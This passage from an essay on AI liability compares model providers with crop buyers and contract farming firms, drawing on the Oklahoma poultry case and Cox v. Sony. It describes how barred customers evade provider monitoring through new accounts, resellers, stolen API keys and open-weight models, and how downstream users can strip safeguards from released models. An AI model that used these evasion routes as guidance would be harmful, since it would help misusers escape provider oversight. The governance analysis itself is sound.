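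The usage policy can also help the provider in court. If it forbids unsafe products for children, the provider can argue that the toymaker broke the contract and is responsible for the harm. This argument is fair if the provider tries to enforce the rule, but a policy that is never enforced protects only the provider. A court could look at whether the provider asked what the customer was building, whether it ever tested such products, and how quickly it acted on complaints.

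### Identity checks and their limits

A ban is more effective if the provider knows whom it has banned. Anthropic says its systems can require customers to prove their identity if they show signs of reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve, and that it bans those who fail. The checks do not apply to everyone, and a copy of the company's help page from April 2026, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), describes them as being introduced for "a few use cases".

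An identity check shows who the customer is, but not what the customer will do. FoloToy is a real company and could have passed one. For careless deployers, asking what they are building and who will use it is more useful. Identity checks can also exclude honest users, since some have no suitable documents and a dissident may have good reason not to give a passport to a foreign company.

Stolen keys are a more serious weakness. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, running the campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. The provider's log is usually the best evidence of who used a model, but in this case it would have identified an innocent business. A court should therefore treat a matching log entry as strong proof of which model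 wrote a text but weaker proof of who asked for it.

### Where barred customers go

Farmers, ranchers and plantation groups evade monitoring by changing the time, the intermediary, the place or the owner's name. Barred AI customers mostly use the last three. Anthropic's 2026 report describes the first four routes in this table:

| Route | Example | What the provider sees | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
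| New accounts | Alibaba allegedly moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts | Apparently new customers | Link accounts to one organisation and ban them together |
| Resellers | The dating-app operator bought access through intermediaries | The reseller's traffic | Make resellers identify their customers |
| Stolen keys | The French-speaking hacker | A legitimate customer's account | Alert owners to unusual use |
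| Another hosted model | Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, allegedly switched to models with weaker safeguards | The customer leaves | Share warnings among providers |
| An open-weight model | A fraudster runs a downloaded copy | Nothing | Act before release |

Zhipu's alleged switch is a form of leakage, in which stronger protection on one model moves the activity without ending it. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff gave up on its Fable model because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model. Each barrier still makes abuse slower and more expensive, and some people will give up.

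Resale also makes it harder to know which model wrote a reply. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anyone injured by one of those answers would have blamed the wrong model. Anthropic also found a reseller that claimed to sell access to Claude but sent customers' requests to another company's model.

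Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its account needs independent support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but that is a different charge. If the forwarding happened as Anthropic describes, a product's name is not enough to identify the model behind it, and investigators would need logs from both companies.

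### Control before release

Providers cannot cut off a user who runs a downloaded copy of their model. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A provider of open weights therefore has to do most of its safety work before release.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this may remove only part of the danger. Suppose a developer's last open-weight model solved 30% of the tasks on a hacking test, and its next one would solve 90% without filtering. If the developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data and the new model solves 80%, the score still rises by 50 points instead of 60.

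The removal would be worth doing, since the model would fail 20% of the tasks instead of 10%. But the public would still receive a much more capable hacking tool than before. This is plausible because general skill at reasoning and programming probably carries over to hacking. In its research on distillation, Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when those answers contain little about dangerous subjects. Someone with suitable data could also train the downloaded model on what the developer left out.

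Providers of open-weight models can keep some control through the licence. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above set levels of users or revenue must display its branding. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

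These terms, which look commercial, could also support accountability. Branding would tell the users of a large app whose model it runs on, though a small toymaker could fall below the threshold. The agreements with hosting businesses may matter more, because many small deployers lack the computers to run a large model and rent access from a host instead. The host can log requests and close accounts, as the provider of a hosted model can, and Moonshot could require it to do both as a condition of the agreement. These requirements would probably cover a careless toymaker, though a fraudster with a private server would escape them.

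## Where the comparison with burning holds and where it breaks

The largest difference between the two chains is timing. A feed mill sets conditions for a crop that already exists and can refuse to buy it after the harm is done, but the provider of an open-weight model has to set its conditions before anyone has used the model, and can only refuse to supply it.

### Refusing to buy and refusing to supply

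A crop buyer can check what a farmer has already done, but a model provider deciding whether to accept a customer has to predict what that customer will do. A sugar mill can see scorch marks on the cane, and a soy trader can look up whether the forest on a plot is still standing. Suppose 1,000 companies apply for access to a hosted model, and 10 of them would put it in a dangerous product. A check at sign-up catches 80% of those 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The provider would turn away 8 dangerous customers and about 50 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in seven would be justified.

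Crop buyers can also impose a harsher penalty than model providers can. A farmer whose crop nobody will buy loses most of a year's income, while a toymaker banned by its model provider loses a tool it can often replace within a day.

The difference is smaller for maize stubble, because farmers burn it after the mill has bought the crop, and for hosted models, because the provider supplies each answer separately and can stop at any time. In its guidance on responsible AI, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, suggests that companies put pressure on customers after a sale by restricting the updates, support or servers that a product needs. A hosted provider can do this by closing an account, but an open-weight provider can withhold only updates and support, which a fraudster may not want.

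The OECD also names foundation models as a likely "control point", a stage where a few firms deal with many others. It recommends concentrating checks at such points. A grain trader and a model provider can both be control points, even though the trader buys from farmers and the provider sells to deployers.

### Why contract farming is the closest match

In contract farming, one firm supplies what the farmer needs and takes the harvest. This arrangement is the closest match because the firm acts before the harm, as a model provider does, and keeps dealing with the farmer who causes it.

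American chicken companies supply birds to growers, who raise them under contract. Growers spread the litter, a mix of droppings and bedding, on fields as cheap fertiliser. Rain washes phosphorus from the litter into rivers, where it feeds algae. In 2005 Oklahoma sued Tyson Foods, Cargill and four other companies over pollution of the Illinois River and its tributaries.

The companies' representatives testified that they did not know whether litter from their birds had harmed the water and had not tried to find out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma (2023) found that each company had known or had reason to know. The industry's trade association had helped publish a 1994 handbook that warned about phosphorus. In its *Judgment* (2025), the court held that the companies had a duty to stop the pollution once they were on notice, and that they were liable for what their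 growers had done. It made each company liable for the whole cost of the clean-up and ordered inspections of every farm at least once a year.

A hosted provider can stop supplying its model to a deployer, much as a chicken company can decline to deliver the next flock. If a consumer group has told the provider that a deployer's product is endangering children, then under the Oklahoma court's reasoning the provider would have a duty to act, and it could not defend itself by saying that it had never looked.

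Prevention can also be cheap for the lead firm. Ed Fite, who ran Oklahoma's scenic rivers agency, testified that he had repeatedly suggested that the poultry companies Tyson and Simmons move the litter out of the area and raise the price of each bird by half a cent to one cent.

But this kind of liability can be very slow. The court ruled 13 years after the trial. In August 2026 an appeals court suspended the judgment because the state and the companies had agreed on a $41 million settlement, and the district court must now decide whether to set the judgment aside (Neeley, 2026, *Stay Advances $41M Poultry Settlement*). The settlement allows at most 40% of the litter to go on local land at first, and 20% from the fifth year. The companies also agreed not to use the settlement as a reason to end growers' contracts. Legislators could protect small AI developers by requiring a similar promise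 from providers, though a provider could still raise its prices until those developers left.

Woods (2015), in *CP maize contract farming in Shan State, Myanmar*, reports that the lead firm, CP, at first provided villages with subsidised seed and fertiliser. When too many farmers had joined for it to manage, it turned to local brokers, who lent farmers seed and cash and bought their harvest, mostly below the market price. Woods concludes that using brokers reduced CP's liability and shifted risk to the farmers. An AI provider could do the same by selling through resellers, and a rule that covered only direct customers would encourage it to.

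Contract farming is still an imperfect match. Every flock produces litter, so a chicken company can be nearly certain that its birds will add to the pollution. Most of an AI provider's customers, however, harm nobody. The Oklahoma court's reasoning applies better to a known fault in a model, which will eventually reach some user, than to one customer's secret fraud.

### What outsiders can see and what providers can read

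Anyone with a satellite image can locate a crop fire, and a land map can connect it to a farm. India's government can count farm fires, though badly. When someone misuses a model, the nearest equivalent to a location is the account key in the provider's log. The provider controls that log, so nobody outside the company can count its careless customers.

Consumer groups can partly fill this gap by buying and testing products, as PIRG did with Kumma. This works for toys sold in shops, but not for a private fraud or a tool that a bank uses internally. Cen and colleagues cite earlier research on an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a firm can see little because it has no contracts with the companies there. A feed mill that buys from brokers has a similar horizon, but it can use satellite images to see the fields beyond the broker.

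A hosted provider can read how a customer uses its model, but a grain buyer has no comparable record of what happens on a farm. A mill may learn that a field burned, but not who lit it or why. A provider may have the customer's written instructions and every answer the model gave, which is a reason to expect more of hosted providers than of mills.

Reading chat logs intrudes on people's privacy far more than photographing fields does. Requiring providers to scan automatically for a few serious dangers, and to have staff examine only the accounts that trigger repeated warnings, would be less intrusive than requiring them to read everything.

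### Mixed smoke and shared authorship

Smoke from many farms mixes, whereas many AI harms involve one victim and the output of one model. Once Helen, the victim of the investment chatbot, has a matching log entry, she does not need to divide her loss among hundreds of possible sources.

Some AI harms do mix, such as those from fake political posts written with several companies' models. The Oklahoma case suggests that a claim can succeed despite mixing if good measurements exist. The chicken companies' expert calculated that cattle manure left 3,136 tons of phosphorus in the area each year, compared with 2,398 from poultry. The court still found that poultry waste was the main cause of the damage, and accepted that some of the phosphorus in the cattle manure came from pastures where farmers had spread poultry waste. The court had decades of water and soil research, but nobody has comparable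 measurements of where fake posts come from.

Several companies can also share responsibility for a single AI answer, since one may supply the training data, another train the model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth deploy it. Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, as a working precedent. As he describes it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. This approach would probably work better for an AI product than for smoke, since a product has a handful of contributors with contracts and records, while smoke can come from thousands of farms.

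### Need and intent

Most farmers burn because they cannot afford the alternative, and a small toymaker that skips safety testing may do so for the same reason. Help with the cost could change what either does, but a company that sets out to commit fraud would have no use for free safety tools.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 expert workshop, also separates reckless use from deliberate misuse. It recommends that product safety policies address recklessness and suggests that misuse may call for wider public safety measures. A provider could apply this distinction by giving careless customers help and a deadline to fix the problem before closing their accounts, while banning fraudsters at once.

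But customers who mean no harm may also hide what they do from a provider. Indian farmers burn to save time and money, yet many seem to have moved their fires to avoid the satellites. A toymaker that fears losing access to its model might likewise describe its product as a gadget for adults.

### Recall and lawful uses

A mill can stop buying from a farm that burns its fields at the next harvest, but a provider cannot recall model weights it has released. Maize seed is a closer comparison. Woods reports that CP's staff estimated the area planted with its maize from the number of bags sold, and that the true area was probably larger because farmers also planted second-generation seed. CP could not count or withdraw that seed. But replanted hybrid maize yields less, so farmers have a reason to return to the company, whereas a copied model works as well as the original and its holder may never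 need the provider again.

Burning bans can be simple because an official only needs to know whether a field burned. A model's answer can be useful to one person and dangerous to another, as instructions for lighting a match are fine for a camper but not for a five-year-old. Some answers are also likely to be protected speech in the United States. A provider therefore cannot set a rule as simple as that of a mill that refuses burned maize.

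American law sometimes protects companies whose services have many lawful uses. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, an internet provider whose customers had infringed music copyrights. Cox was not liable because it had neither induced the infringement nor tailored its service to it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* applies the same reasoning to AI tools that people use to infringe copyright, and stresses that knowing about misuse is not enough to make a provider liable.

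In the Oklahoma case, by contrast, knowledge created a duty to act. The rulings do not contradict each other, because *Cox* concerns copyright while Oklahoma relied mainly on nuisance and trespass. Cox also only carried its customers' files, whereas a model generates the harmful text itself. An AI provider sued over a user's crime will probably cite *Cox* anyway, and a judge may find the ruling's reasoning persuasive where the model did little more than answer an ordinary question.

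### Four lessons for hosted and open-weight models

Reed and colleagues suggest allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A provider that hosts its model can keep all of these while customers use it. An open-weight provider contributes just as much, but loses most of its knowledge and control when it releases the model. The lessons from burning therefore need to be judged separately for each kind of model.

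| Lesson from burning | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the harm to its source | **Carries over if changed.** Account logs replace plot maps, but outsiders need a way to check them | **Fails.** A test may identify the model but not the person who ran it |
| Pledge to refuse wrongdoers | **Carries over if changed.** Banned customers can switch, so providers have to share warnings | **Fails.** The provider has no further dealings to end |
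| Presume responsibility unless the firm disproves it | **Carries over.** The provider holds the records that could clear it | **Carries over if changed.** The presumption should cover only the model's condition at release |
| Expect evasion when monitoring | **Carries over.** Barred customers return under other names | **Carries over if changed.** Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards |

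Tracing a harm to a deployer should not end the investigation. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not make it responsible for layers of the system it cannot control. A useful trace would therefore record both the account that requested the answer and the version of the model that produced it. Some tracing is also possible for open-weight models that run on a hosting company's servers. Partnership on AI notes that hosting services may be able to monitor use in much the same way as application developers.

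Pledges are harder to copy because they depend on companies refusing violators together, as the soy traders did. The OECD encourages companies to combine their leverage, but only within competition law. AI providers could share warnings about dangerous accounts and let each company decide how to respond, which carries less legal risk than a joint blacklist but is also weaker. An open-weight provider could still promise not to release a model that fails certain safety tests. That promise would cover the provider's own conduct, and outsiders could check it only if they could test the model before release.

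Presumptions work best when the defendant can disprove them. Suppose Helen shows that the investment app was paying for one provider's hosted model in the month she lost her money. A court could presume that this model wrote the messages, and the provider could rebut the presumption by showing that its logs contain no match. If it had deleted the logs, the presumption would stand.

The same presumption would be unfair to an open-weight provider, which never had a log to search. A court could instead presume that a dangerous weakness was present at release unless the provider produced test records showing otherwise. Hilbert would reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream strips out its safeguards, and the test records would help a court judge how easy those safeguards were to remove.

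Some victims will have nobody to sue. For harms with uncertain causes, Hilbert cites the American vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without the government finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay victims of untraceable open-weight models. But it would make providers more careful only if their contributions depended on how safe their models were.

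The lesson about evasion applies to AI with the least change. India changed its monitoring hours after burning moved to the evening. A provider that hosts its model can keep its checks unpredictable by testing randomly chosen customer products, since a customer who has learned to write harmless-looking prompts may not have disguised the product itself. With open weights, the developer has to do this kind of checking before release. Partnership on AI describes tests in which the developer fine-tunes its own model to behave as badly as possible, to see what someone could do with it after removing its safeguards.

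### The case against the comparison

A critic could accept all these adjustments and still reject the comparison, because the choice of analogy partly determines the answer. Crop burning involves visible smoke, poor farmers and a rich company in the middle, so it makes provider liability seem natural, whereas a comparison with an internet provider such as Cox suggests that model providers should not be liable. AI also lacks most of the conditions that made the soy moratorium work, including a harm that stays visible from space for years. Policymakers who borrow from the moratorium may therefore expect too much of providers' promises.

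*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) objects to borrowed frameworks more generally. It argues that risk-based rules work poorly for systems that evolve unpredictably, and that rules based on individual rights don't account for how AI changes decision-making across society. It calls this borrowing an "analogy trap" and proposes treating AI as a societal actor alongside states, firms and individuals.

The critic is right that evidence from crop burning cannot settle who ought to pay for AI harms. Its figures don't apply to AI either. For example, the soy moratorium's effect on deforestation is no guide to how many frauds a provider's bans would prevent.

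A comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many of their uses of the analogy did not depend on a close match, such as describing strategic problems precisely, learning from failed policies, and getting ambitious proposals taken seriously. Hatz argues that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The two failures in the table offer lessons of this kind, because they give legislators reason not to rely on usage policies once a model's weights are public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also draws on the histories of tobacco and energy companies, while accepting that no two situations are entirely parallel and that AI companies' motives may differ.

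A lesson from crop burning should carry over to AI only if its cause exists in both. Farmers can evade satellites because they know when the satellites pass and gain by avoiding them. This lesson should carry over, because a banned customer who knows what triggered the ban can avoid triggering it again and has a similar motive to do so. The soy traders' shared evidence depended on public satellite images, which have no equivalent in AI, so that lesson should not carry over.

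The best protection against a slanted analogy is to compare it with others. Judges will use analogies anyway, because they reason from earlier rulings about component makers, therapists and internet providers. Comparing *Cox* with the chicken companies shows that it matters for AI whether the company merely carried what its customer sent or supplied the thing that caused the damage. Treating AI as a societal actor would not help a court decide which company should repay Helen's $40,000, and it might encourage companies to blame the system itself, a defence that California has already abolished.
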